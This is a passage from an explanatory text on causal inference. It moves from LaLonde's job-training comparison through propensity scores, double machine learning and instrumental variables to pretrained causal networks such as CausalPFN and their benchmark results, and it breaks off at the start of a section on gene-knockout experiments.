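Two decades before Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records, an economist checked observational methods against a randomised trial. The trial tested National Supported Work, an American programme of the mid-1970s that gave temporary jobs to people who struggled to find work, such as former offenders, former drug addicts, school dropouts and mothers on welfare. The organisers chose at random which qualified applicants got a place.

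*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) kept the trial's trainees but replaced its control group with people from national surveys. It then tested whether the standard methods of the time would recover the trial's result.

### Replacing the control group

In 1978, after the programme, the 297 male trainees earned $5,976 on average and the 425 men in the control group earned $5,090, so the trial's estimated effect was $886 a year. LaLonde replaced the control group with 2,493 men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and, separately, with 15,992 men from the Current Population Survey (CPS). Most of these men had ordinary jobs. In 1975, before the training, the PSID men earned $19,056 on average and the CPS men earned $13,650, while the trainees earned $3,066.

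| Method | Trial's control group | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference in growth, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings | $897 | −$2,380 | −$1,543 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race | $802 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
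| Adjusted for all recorded variables | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

With the trial's own control group, the choice of method hardly mattered. With the survey groups, the estimates ranged from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714, and most had the wrong sign. The trial's result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$50 to $1,820, so it can't show whether $195 or $1,714 is closer to the truth, but it rules out a loss of thousands of dollars.

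Comparing earnings growth came closest to the experimental estimate, but LaLonde explained that economists would not have trusted it because the trainees' earnings had dropped shortly before they joined. The drop was partly bad luck, so their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without the programme.

### Finding comparable people

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba argued that the surveys did include suitable men for comparison, mixed in with thousands who had steady jobs. To find them, they used the *propensity score*, the probability that a person gets the treatment given their measured characteristics. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin had proved in 1983 that if adjusting for a set of characteristics removes all confounding, adjusting for the score alone does too. Researchers can therefore compare people with similar scores instead of matching them on ten variables at once.

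One way to use the score is weighting. The hormone therapy studies weighted people to represent a whole population, but nobody wants to know what the programme would do for men with steady jobs. To estimate its average effect on the people who took part, each trainee counts once and a survey man with score e gets the weight

e / (1 − e)

Suppose 100 trainees and 100 survey men are unemployed dropouts, and 10 trainees and 990 survey men are employed graduates. The scores are 0.5 for the dropouts and 0.01 for the graduates, so the survey men get weights of 1 and about 0.0101. The weighted survey group then contains 100 unemployed dropouts and 10 employed graduates, the same mix as the trainees.

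Weighting becomes unreliable when overlap is poor. A survey man with a score of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so his earnings alone could determine the estimate. Dehejia and Wahba discarded survey men whose scores were below the lowest trainee's, then grouped or matched the others by score.

Their estimates came close to the trial's result. But they kept only the 185 male trainees with suitable records of 1974 earnings, because two years of past earnings predict later earnings better than one. These men had been out of work more than LaLonde's original group, and the trial's estimate for them was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) report that modern methods still give mostly negative estimates for LaLonde's original group of men, as Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found earlier.

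### Why a good predictor can give a bad estimate

LaLonde's regressions assumed that earnings change in simple, fixed ways with age and schooling. Machine learning doesn't require that assumption. But a model that accurately predicts earnings from job training and all the other variables can give a wrong estimate of the effect of training, even when the data include every confounder.

*Regularisation*, any technique that keeps a learner from fitting its training data too closely, can distort the estimated effect of a programme. A common version adds a penalty for large coefficients to the loss, which shrinks them towards zero. This often makes predictions more accurate by reducing the influence of noise. But if job training is assigned at random and adds $1,000 to earnings, a penalty that shrinks its coefficient by 10% will produce an estimate of $900. A stronger penalty might remove job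 training from the model altogether. Predictions would be only slightly less accurate, since earnings vary by many thousands of dollars for other reasons.

Exempting the treatment from the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because shrinking the other coefficients lets confounding back in. Let T be how much training people get and Y their later earnings, both measured from the average. Let X be a score for disadvantage, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let V be random variation in training, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that

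T = X + V

Y = 0.2T − X + noise

Training (T) raises earnings (Y) by 0.2 per unit, but disadvantaged people get more training and earn less, so a regression of Y on T alone gives −0.3. Subtracting the exact effect of disadvantage (X) on earnings, −X, from Y before running the regression would give the correct 0.2. If a regularised learner estimates that effect as −0.9X, a tenth of the confounding remains and the regression gives 0.15, which is 25% too low.

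As the dataset grows, the confidence interval can narrow around the wrong number. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can happen because a flexible learner's error typically shrinks more slowly than the random error in the estimated effect. One of the paper's simulations used a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The estimates were centred far from the true effect, although the simulated problem seemed to suit random forests.

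### Two models, a correction and causal forests

The *T-learner* ("T" for "two") trains one model on treated people and another on untreated people, so it needs no treatment coefficient. For each person, the estimated effect is the first model's prediction minus the second's.

The T-learner works well when both groups are large. But suppose untreated men with 8 years of schooling earn $4,000 and those with 12 years earn $8,000, both levels of schooling are equally common, and training has no effect. If there are very few trainees, a regularised model fitted to their data might leave out schooling and predict $6,000 for everyone. The T-learner would then estimate that training raises earnings by $2,000 for the less educated men and lowers them by $2,000 for the others.

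Combining an outcome model with propensity weights gives some protection. Such a method starts with the outcome model's predictions and then corrects them using the weighted prediction errors. In the invented hospital from the introduction, 70% of patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. Suppose an outcome model ignores severity and predicts 58% for every treated patient. Among the 400 severe patients who got the drug, 200 recovered, 32 fewer than predicted. Among the 100 mild ones, 90 recovered, 32 more than predicted. With weights of 1.25 and 5, the correction is

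(−32 × 1.25 + 32 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.12

Adding this to 0.58 gives the correct 0.70. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each severity group, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 0.70. Statisticians call such methods *doubly robust* because they need only one of the two models to be right, though the estimate can be wrong if both models are.

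Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed causal forests to estimate how an effect differs between kinds of people. A causal tree splits the data to separate people with large treatment effects from people with small ones, whereas an ordinary decision tree separates high outcomes from low ones. If the programme helped older men more, for instance, the causal tree might split the data by age. In the basic version, one part of the data determines the splits and another provides the estimates, since otherwise the tree would pick out groups whose effects looked large by chance. The forest averages the estimates from many trees. Like the other methods here, it assumes no unmeasured confounding.

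### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov and colleagues designed double machine learning so that moderate errors in the predictors would do little harm. In its simplest form, it assumes that

Y = θT + g(X) + noise

where θ is the effect we want and g can be any function of the measured confounders X. The method has five steps.

1. Split the sample at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, train one learner to predict Y from X, without using T, and another to predict T from X.
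3. In the second half, subtract the predictions from the actual values. The residuals are what X could not predict.
4. Regress the residuals of Y on the residuals of T. The slope is an estimate of θ.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

To see why this works, suppose the learners are perfect. The best prediction of Y from X is θ times the best prediction of T, plus g(X). Subtracting it from the equation for Y removes g(X) and leaves

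residual of Y = θ × (residual of T) + noise

The residual of T is the part of a person's training that their measured characteristics don't explain. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this part is as good as random.

Now suppose the learners are imperfect. Let a(X) be the error in predicting T, and let b(X) be the error in g(X) that the two predictions imply. If V is the truly unpredictable part of T, the residuals are

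residual of T = V + a(X)

residual of Y = θ(V + a(X)) + b(X) + noise

In a large sample, the slope is therefore close to

θ + mean of a(X)b(X) / (mean of V² + mean of a(X)²)

So the bias depends on the product of the two errors. In the disadvantage example, suppose regularisation shrinks both predictions by 10%. Then a(X) is 0.1X and b(X) is −0.1X, and their product averages −0.01. The estimate is 0.2 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.19. The earlier approach gave 0.15 because its error of 0.1 was not multiplied by a second small error.

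With 10,000 people, the random error in such an estimate is around 1/√10,000, or 0.01, about the same as the remaining bias. The usual requirement for the bias to become negligible in larger samples is that each learner's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people. With 10,000 people, n^(−1/4) is 0.1.

Splitting the sample also keeps memorisation from distorting the estimate. If a learner memorised the earnings of everyone it trained on, their residuals would all be zero, and so would the estimated effect, whatever the true value of θ. Predicting only for people outside the training data avoids this, and swapping the halves lets everyone's data contribute to the estimate. Researchers often use more than two parts, training on all but one each time.

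The result can still depend on the learner. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online platform, with the text of the job adverts among the controls. Reasonable learners gave estimates different enough to change the economic conclusion. Ahrens and colleagues also warn that the mathematical guarantees often don't cover learners with their default settings. If the relationships involve many variables and have no simplifying structure, no known learner improves fast enough with more data for the guarantees to hold.

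Stith and colleagues also complain that, with most of these methods, researchers have to choose, tune and train a new model for every dataset. Pretrained networks are meant to avoid this.

### What perfect prediction leaves out

Suppose people's training and earnings also depend on a second kind of disadvantage, W, which nobody measured:

T = X + W + V

Y = 0.2T − X − W + noise

If W has variance 1 and is unrelated to X and V, double machine learning gives −0.3 even with perfect learners and unlimited data, because the residual of T now contains W, which also lowers earnings. Like double machine learning, propensity weighting, T-learners and causal forests can adjust flexibly for measured confounders but not for unmeasured ones, except where a measured variable acts as a proxy for them.

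Imbens and Xu used Dehejia and Wahba's data to test nine methods of adjustment, including propensity weighting, a simple T-learner, double machine learning and a doubly robust method based on random forests. With the CPS men as the comparison group, every method gave a positive estimate, and several were close to the trial's $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

The researchers then improved overlap by removing trainees without good counterparts and matching the others to similar men from the surveys. The methods' estimates became more similar. For the trainees who remained in the CPS comparison, the estimates clustered around the trial's result for that group, $1,911. For those who remained in the PSID comparison, the trial's result was $306, and the estimates were all negative but too imprecise to rule out that figure.

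Estimates for particular kinds of men were much less accurate than the estimate of the average effect. A causal forest trained on the trial's data estimated effects from −$236 to $3,817, depending on a man's characteristics. When trained on the trainees and the CPS men, it estimated effects from −$5,667 to $7,102. The errors largely cancelled out, so the average was close to the trial's.

Imbens and Xu also ran *placebo tests*, which estimate the effect of a treatment on something it cannot have changed. They estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place, and adjusted for the other characteristics, including earnings in 1974. With the trial's control group, the estimated effect was close to zero, as it should be. With either survey group, every method gave a large negative estimate.

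This is a serious warning, but it doesn't prove the main estimates are wrong. The main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test cannot do, and that adjustment may remove much of the confounding. But the trainees may have differed in ways the surveys did not record, such as perseverance. Imbens and Xu think the good results with the CPS men may have given researchers false confidence, because the same methods fail on other versions of the data.

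Passing a placebo test doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. LaLonde found 118 women in the PSID who had been on welfare and out of work, and whose 1975 earnings were within $100 of the female trainees'. With this group, all his methods gave similar estimates of about $3,000, but the effect measured in the trial was only $851. A researcher without the trial results would have had little reason to doubt the larger figure.

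### Using a random offer

An *instrumental variable* can deal with unmeasured confounders. It affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and has no common cause with the outcome. A randomised offer that some people turn down is an example.

Suppose organisers offer training to a random half of a large group, and 40% of those with an offer accept. No one else can get the training. The people who would accept earn $5,000 without training and $6,000 with it. The others have better prospects and earn $7,000. The averages are then

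with an offer: 0.4 × $6,000 + 0.6 × $7,000 = $6,600

without an offer: 0.4 × $5,000 + 0.6 × $7,000 = $6,200

Comparing people who accepted with people who declined would suggest that training lowers earnings by $1,000. Comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not avoids this confounding, because the offer was random. The difference is $400, but it is an average over the whole group, and only 40% of people with an offer got any training. Dividing by that share gives the effect on those who did:

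effect = (mean outcome with offer − mean outcome without offer) / (share treated with offer − share treated without offer)

= $400 / (0.4 − 0) = $1,000

The researchers did not have to measure why some people declined. Their estimate applies only to people who take the training because of the offer, and might not hold for those who would turn it down. If people could also get training without an offer, the researchers would have to assume that the offer discouraged nobody from training, as with the draft lottery.

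The assumption that the offer works only through training is often the hardest to defend. An encouraging letter might lead people to look for jobs even if they decline the training. Any such effect biases the estimate more when fewer people accept. If the letter alone raised average earnings by $20 and only 2% of people accepted, dividing by 0.02 would add $1,000 to the estimate.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

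LaLonde's data cover a few hundred trainees in one programme. Facebook has run advertising experiments on billions of users, which allow a much larger test. It randomly assigns users to a control group that never sees a company's ad or to a test group that may see it. Some people in the test group don't see the ad, for example because they rarely visit the site or another company wins the auction for the advertising space.

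*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 such experiments. In one of them, 0.304% of the test group registered on the advertiser's website, compared with 0.165% of the control group, a difference of 0.139 percentage points. Only 35% of the test group saw the ad. Random assignment can serve as an instrument, so the ad's effect on those who saw it was 0.139/0.35, or about 0.4 percentage points.

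The researchers then set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who had not, as a company without an experiment would have to do. In the same campaign, 0.642% of people who saw the ad registered, compared with 0.119% of those who did not, a gap of 0.52 percentage points. People who saw ads were more active online, and Facebook's software was designed to show ads to likely customers.

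Adjusting for age, sex, activity on Facebook and other characteristics helped in some campaigns. In one, the ad increased purchases by 73% among those who saw it. The unadjusted comparison gave 316%, and the methods that used the most data mostly gave estimates between 74% and 100%. In another campaign, the true increase was about 2.4%, but the lowest estimate was 1,306%. In half the campaigns with data on purchases, all the methods were wrong by more than a factor of three.

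Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the test in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments, using more than 5,000 variables about each user and deep neural networks as the learners. They compared double machine learning with a method that groups people by propensity score. The table gives the median increase among people who saw the ads.

| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity score groups | Double machine learning |
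|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental results, but its median error was still 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps. It improved on the raw comparison in about four-fifths of cases, though about three-quarters of its estimates differed from the experimental result by more than chance could explain.

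Advertising is an unusually hard test because the effects are small and Facebook's software chooses who sees an ad partly by predicting who will buy. The emulated drug trials, most of which compared two similar drugs, agreed with real trials far more often.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Whether someone sees an ad depends on auction details such as the competing bids and the latest predictions about that person, and Facebook doesn't keep most of these details for measuring the effects of ads. They cite a 2021 study by the marketing researcher Srinivas Tunuguntla, who built an ad-buying system that recorded every bid. With those records, a method with no control group accurately recovered the effect found in a randomised experiment.

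## Neural networks trained on simulated causal models

Facebook's records don't show what a user who saw an ad would have bought without it, so they can't provide the correct causal effects for training a neural network. A simulated causal model can, because researchers can intervene in it and record what changes. In 2025 three research groups used such simulations to train neural networks that estimate causal effects from a new table of observational data without retraining.

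All three are *prior-data fitted networks*, a design that Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022 for ordinary prediction. The network is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on millions of simulated tables. It then takes as input an entire new table and a case with a missing outcome, and predicts that outcome. The best-known example, TabPFN, often predicts more accurately than models fitted to each table separately.

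### The training loop

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, kept this design but changed what the network has to predict. Their training loop has five steps.

1. Draw a structural causal model at random, with its graph, equations and noise terms.
2. Run it to produce an observational table D. Each row has a case's characteristics, treatment and outcome. The model's own equation sets the treatment, so the table contains whatever confounding the model has.
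3. Draw new cases from the same model and note their characteristics x before treatment. Pick a treatment t for each at random, replace the treatment equation with that value, and compute the outcome y.
4. Give the network D, x and t, and have it output a probability for every possible outcome. Adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the simulated y.
5. Discard the model and draw another.

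The loss is

L(θ) = average of −log q_θ(y | do(t), x, D)

where θ stands for the network's internal numbers and q_θ for the probabilities it outputs. The average runs over simulated models, tables, cases and treatments. This is the log loss of an ordinary predictor, except that D comes from the original program and y from the altered one. Pearl's argument that changing the loss cannot lift a learner above association therefore doesn't apply, because the training data now include the results of interventions, even if only simulated ones.

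Training took 48 hours on one graphics card, but answering a question about a new table is much quicker. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports that CausalPFN, a similar network, needs about 0.03 seconds on a graphics card for a table of several hundred rows.

Developers can train ordinary predictors on real tables as well as simulated ones, because real tables already contain the outcome to predict, but they have to train causal networks on simulated data.

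Robertson and colleagues checked whether the new target mattered by training a second network, "Dont-PFN", on the same simulated models to predict ordinary observed outcomes. On simulated data from six kinds of causal graph, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN. The advantage disappeared in a further test where treatment was unrelated to the other variables, as expected, because observing and intervening then give the same answer. Do-PFN also did about as well as methods that had been given the true graph. But the test data were generated in much the same way as the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well Do-PFN would work on real hospital data.

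### What the network learns to compute

In the introduction's hospital, the log loss drove a learner towards 58%, the recovery rate among treated patients. Here it drives the network towards an average over simulated models:

P(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ_m P(y | do(t), x, m) P(m | x, D)

Each m is a model that the simulator can draw, and P(m | x, D) is the probability that m produced the table and the new case. In Bayesian terms, the simulator is the prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data.

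The two coin models from the discussion of smoking produce the same records, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9 in model A, where X causes Y, and 0.5 in model B, where a hidden coin determines both. Suppose a simulator draws A and B equally often. No number of records can show which model produced them, so the best possible network outputs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is wrong for both. The output rises to 0.86 if the simulator draws A nine times out of ten, and to 0.9 if it draws only A.

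The causal assumptions are therefore built into the simulator. An analyst using adjustment must assume there is no hidden cause, whereas the user of a pretrained network accepts its developers' assumptions about how common and how strong hidden causes are.

### Three networks and their simulators

CausalPFN, by Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues, and CausalFM use the same loop with other targets and simulators. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalFM. The sizes in the table are from Stith and colleagues.

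| | Do-PFN | CausalPFN | CausalFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The outcome under a chosen treatment | The mean outcome under a chosen treatment, among people with given characteristics | The difference between a person's outcomes with and without treatment |
| Simulator draws | Random graphs, some with hidden confounders | Only models with overlap and no unmeasured confounding | Models for one setting at a time: adjustment, front-door or instrumental variable |
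| Internal numbers | 7.3 million | 20 million | 2.7 million |

The prediction target affects what uncertainty a network can represent. In the coin example, a network that predicts outcomes, as Do-PFN does, would give Y = 1 a probability of 0.7, the same answer it would give if the true rate were known to be 70%. A network that predicts the mean, as CausalPFN does, could put half its probability on 0.9 and half on 0.5, so the user can see that two explanations remain.

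Training on the mean outcome requires its value for every case, which would be slow to estimate by averaging thousands of simulated outcomes. CausalPFN instead uses the random equations to generate the mean directly, then adds noise to get the observed outcome.

CausalFM estimates a counterfactual quantity, the difference between two outcomes for the same person. Real data can determine the mean of this difference if the assumptions hold, but they generally can't determine how much it varies between similar people. That part of CausalFM's output therefore depends on the simulator even with unlimited data.

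### When the answer converges to the truth

Robertson and colleagues prove that their training brings the network's predictions as close as possible to the true results of interventions, on average over the simulated models. They point out that this doesn't mean the network can estimate every effect. In the coin example, the best answer on average is 0.7, even though that is never the correct value.

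Balazadeh and colleagues proved that, as the table grows, the mean of a perfectly trained CausalPFN's output converges to the true value of its target if and only if that value is identifiable across the models the simulator can draw. With enough data, only models that fit the table keep any weight in this mean. If the target is identifiable, these models all agree on its value, so the mean equals that value. If they disagree, the mean stays somewhere between their answers, however large the table grows. The result also requires that the real system be one the simulator could have drawn.

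Ma and colleagues prove a related theorem and use it to criticise Do-PFN. Under fairly weak conditions, a network will not converge to the truth if its training simulator gives any weight to models that break the identifying assumptions, unless the errors happen to cancel. They want users to decide first, from subject knowledge, whether adjustment, a front-door mediator or an instrument is appropriate, then choose the network trained for that setting.

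Robertson and colleagues deliberately included hidden confounders in their simulated models so that the network would report more uncertainty when the data can't determine the causal effect. In their simulations, the network did this and even outperformed other methods when a confounder was hidden, perhaps because equations of a particular form produce patterns in the data that narrow down the possible effects.

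Both positions have a drawback. A network trained only on models like A will output 0.9 with high confidence when the truth is model B. Do-PFN's uncertainty estimates are more accurate in principle, but they are only as good as its simulator's mix of hidden causes, and nobody knows the right mix for medicine or economics. The simulator's assumptions are also harder to challenge, since a doctor can dispute the claim that there is no unmeasured confounding but few could dispute a probability distribution over random graphs.

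### Simulated versions of LaLonde's data

In September 2026, Stith and colleagues compared the three networks with conventional methods on data based on LaLonde's job-training study. The data came from generative models that other researchers had fitted to the trainees and the survey men. These models produce artificial people with realistic characteristics and known effects. The simulated earnings depend only on recorded characteristics, so there is no unmeasured confounding. An automated search tuned the conventional methods, spending up to 15 minutes on each component model.

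The individual error in the table is the root-mean-square error, in thousands of dollars, in the estimated effects for people with given characteristics. The average error is the error in the estimated average treatment effect, as a share of the true effect.

| Method | Individual error, CPS | Individual error, PSID | Average error, CPS | Average error, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
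| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 | 15.45 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 30 minutes |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 seconds |

CausalPFN roughly matched the tuned T-learner in about a hundredth of the time on the same type of processor. This is impressive for a network that had not been trained on the data, though the T-learner estimated the average effect much better on the PSID version. Cresswell, who helped create the benchmark, also worked on CausalPFN, but an independent run in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) supports the result, with errors on the CPS version of 8.96 for CausalPFN and 9.22 for a T-learner.

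Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the average effect almost to zero. Do-PFN's average error of 0.88 means it recovered only about 12% of the true effect. Because the errors were so similar in both versions of the data, Stith and colleagues attribute them to a systematic tendency rather than unstable estimates. Ma and Wolfinger also found average errors between 0.87 and 1.00 for the two networks.

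CausalFM's errors on individual effects are therefore roughly as large as those from guessing that job training affects nobody. On the CPS data, CausalPFN's error is only about a quarter lower than the error from that guess, and the T-learner's is no better.

Ma and colleagues had earlier reported a different ranking on their own simulated version of the job-training data. CausalFM had the lowest error, 0.478, followed by Do-PFN with 0.482 and CausalPFN with 0.528. The gaps are small next to the standard deviations, which were between 0.16 and 0.20, but the reversal suggests that the choice of simulated outcomes can determine which network ranks first.

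### Does the causal training help?

If there is no unmeasured confounding, an ordinary predictor such as TabPFN already estimates the right quantity when given the treatment and every confounder. The causal loss can still make a difference because it tests the network on both treatments for every kind of person, whereas the ordinary loss rarely tests it on treatments that a given kind of person seldom gets.

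Ma and Wolfinger's results fit this explanation. They ran TabPFN without any causal training on four benchmarks. It had lower individual errors than CausalPFN on two, and was only slightly worse on the CPS version of the job-training data, with an error of 9.38 against 8.96. On the PSID version it was much worse, with 20.48 against 14.40. Few of the survey men in that version resemble the trainees, so a predictor has few examples for comparing trainees with similar untrained men.

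### Intervals that miss the truth

A doctor also needs to know how far off an estimate could be. In March 2026, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues tested this in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, using simulations based on two sets of patient records.

One set covered 570 patients who had an endoscopy of the bile and pancreatic ducts. The treatment was a cut in the muscle around the pancreatic duct, and the outcome was inflammation of the pancreas. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, hospital and a disorder of that muscle, and took the treatment and outcome rates in each group as the truth. They drew 1,000 artificial datasets of each size from those rates. The other set covered 2,260 breast cancer patients. The treatment was chemotherapy, and the outcome was death or recurrence within five years. In both sets, the methods had data on every confounder, and every group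 had some chance of each treatment, so CausalPFN's assumptions held.

A 95% interval should contain the true effect in 95% of datasets. The table shows how often each method's interval did.

| Method | Endoscopy, 200 patients | Endoscopy, 1,000 patients | Breast cancer, 200 patients | Breast cancer, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 76.8% | 19.0% | 74.8% | 19.7% |
| Adjustment with logistic regression | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
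| Propensity weights from TabPFN | 94.3% | 95.2% | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| CausalPFN | 76.3% | 54.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

With 200 endoscopy patients, CausalPFN's intervals were no more reliable than those from an unadjusted comparison. Logistic regression did far better, even though the researchers deliberately used a simple version that ignored interactions between the variables. The regression took only three seconds, so CausalPFN's speed is no great advantage on a dataset like this.

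The intervals failed partly because they were too narrow. With 200 endoscopy patients, CausalPFN's intervals averaged 14 percentage points wide, compared with 21 for logistic regression. The estimates were also biased. The unadjusted comparison was wrong by about 6 percentage points on average and CausalPFN's estimates by about 3, so CausalPFN seems to have removed only half of the confounding. When the researchers removed this bias from the calculation, the intervals still contained the true value only about 85% of the time.

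Stith and colleagues object that Mourao and colleagues may not have applied CausalPFN's calibration step, which is meant to correct the width of its intervals. That could explain some of the failures, but wider intervals would still be centred on the wrong number. CausalPFN's bias also stayed at about 3 points when the number of patients rose from 200 to 1,000, with no sign of the convergence that the theorem describes for a perfectly trained network with unlimited data.

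TabPFN's results suggest that pretraining is not the problem. When the researchers used TabPFN only to estimate propensity scores and did the weighting themselves, the endoscopy intervals were almost exactly as reliable as they should be. But this took 13 minutes with 200 patients and more than 90 minutes with 1,000, mainly because they repeated the calculation on 599 resampled datasets to get each interval.

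### The same world with different columns

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, looked more closely at how the networks go wrong. They simulated 40 systems and gave the networks four tables of data from each. The four tables contained the same people, treatments and outcomes, but each added different data: the confounder, a mediator, an instrument, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. Each table was enough to identify the effect, by a different formula.

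CausalFM had the lowest error in the version with the instrument, but no causal network was best in the other three. In those, the best method was TabPFN combined with an explicit formula that the researchers had chosen, such as the front-door formula. This combination is close to Pearl's division of labour between causal assumptions and statistical learning.

Jung and colleagues then changed the simulated systems in two ways. First they reversed the confounding without changing the treatment's effect. A good estimate should have stayed the same, but CausalPFN's estimates changed noticeably. This is unsurprising when the confounder is hidden, because CausalPFN never trained on such cases. Next they doubled the effect. Do-PFN's estimates did not track the change, which fits the shrinkage that Stith and colleagues found.

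Jung and colleagues also ran placebo tests, in which the true effect is zero, on data from three real randomised trials. CausalFM had the lowest error of all the methods on one trial and did well on the other two. But a network that shrinks every estimate towards zero will do well on such tests whether or not it can detect a real effect.

### Faults and repairs

Several groups tried to fix these problems in 2026, and Stith and colleagues summarise much of their work. Valentyn Melnychuk and colleagues found that some of the networks give biased estimates of the average effect, and suspect that the simulators used to train them draw too many causal models with little confounding. A network trained on such models learns that the raw difference between treated and untreated people is usually close to the truth, so it adjusts too little. CausalPFN's half-corrected estimates in the endoscopy data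 would fit this explanation, although Mourao and colleagues did not test it.

Melnychuk and colleagues add a correction after the network produces its answer. Another group trains the network further for the particular task to make up for cases its simulator rarely generated, which loses some of the convenience of a network that needs no retraining. Developers have little other guidance, because as of September 2026 nobody had published a study of what makes a good simulator for causal networks.

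Variables measured after treatment cause a different error. If a user includes the blood pressure reading from the hospital example in the introduction, a network trained for ordinary adjustment will treat it like any other characteristic and may remove part of the drug's effect from its estimate. Ham and colleagues studied this error and proposed a way to filter out such variables. A filter may catch many of them, but as the hospital example showed, one that uses only the table can't catch them all. A user who knows when each variable was measured can leave out those measured after treatment.

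Users often know some of the causal relationships between their variables, but the first networks could not use this knowledge. Arik Reuter and colleagues built one that accepts a partial causal graph as extra input. The user states which variables are direct or indirect causes of which others, and leaves the rest open. This information changes how strongly the network connects the corresponding columns, and it made the estimates considerably more accurate in their experiments. Other networks output a causal graph.

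Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, describe a network for factory sensor data that outputs warnings with its estimates. Their simulator includes pairs of variables that are related only through a confounder, so the network also learns to estimate the probability that an effect is zero and the probability that it is identifiable. The researchers, who work for the company ProfitOps, call these outputs heuristics, not guarantees. They are right to be cautious, because a warning based only on the records would have to be the same for models A and B.

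Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network to return a lower and an upper bound instead of a warning. The user sets a limit on hidden confounding, called Γ, which restricts how much the hidden cause may differ between people who got a particular treatment and all people with the same recorded characteristics. In the coin example, the bounds on P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) would both be 0.9 if Γ allowed no hidden confounding, and would widen to 0.45 and 0.95 if Γ allowed unlimited hidden confounding.

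This network is harder to train because each simulated model has only one true effect, while the bounds are the highest and lowest effects among all the models that fit the same data and stay within the limit. To calculate the bounds for each simulated case, the researchers search for the hidden cause that makes the mean outcome as high or as low as possible, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. They vary the penalty to get bounds for many values of Γ. Once trained, the network produces bounds for a new table far faster than methods that repeat the search for every case.

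A simpler approach is to train a network on effects in models with hidden confounders and use the middle 95% of its predictions as the bounds. Balazadeh and colleagues do this for instrumental variables and report more reliable bounds than older methods gave. Javurek and colleagues reject the approach because the data can't determine where the effect lies between the bounds, so the spread of predictions there depends only on the simulator. If the simulator drew model B one time in a hundred and model A otherwise, the 95% interval would leave out 0.5 even if model B were true. Their own network avoids this problem, but the user still has to choose Γ and can't tell from the table how large it should be.

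## Gene knockouts: learning causal structure from data

Developers train causal networks on simulations because tables of real interventions with known results are scarce. Cell biology is an exception. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, researchers can switch off a chosen gene in a living cell (a knockout) or turn its activity down (a knockdown). In a *Perturb-seq* experiment, they do this for hundreds of genes across many thousands of cells, usually one gene per cell, then count the RNA molecules in each cell to measure how active its other genes are.

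Each cell loses a gene largely at random, so the experiment resembles a randomised trial with hundreds of treatments. Counting the RNA destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after a knockout. Instead, they compare cells that lost a gene with undisturbed ones.

In most of the earlier examples, an analyst supplied the causal graph. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to learn the graph from data. Biologists want a map of which genes regulate which, partly to find drug targets. Perturb-seq is one of the few ways they can check a learned graph against many real interventions.

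### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Suppose gene Z is directly linked to genes X and Y, which are not directly linked to each other. The arrows on the two links can point in four ways.

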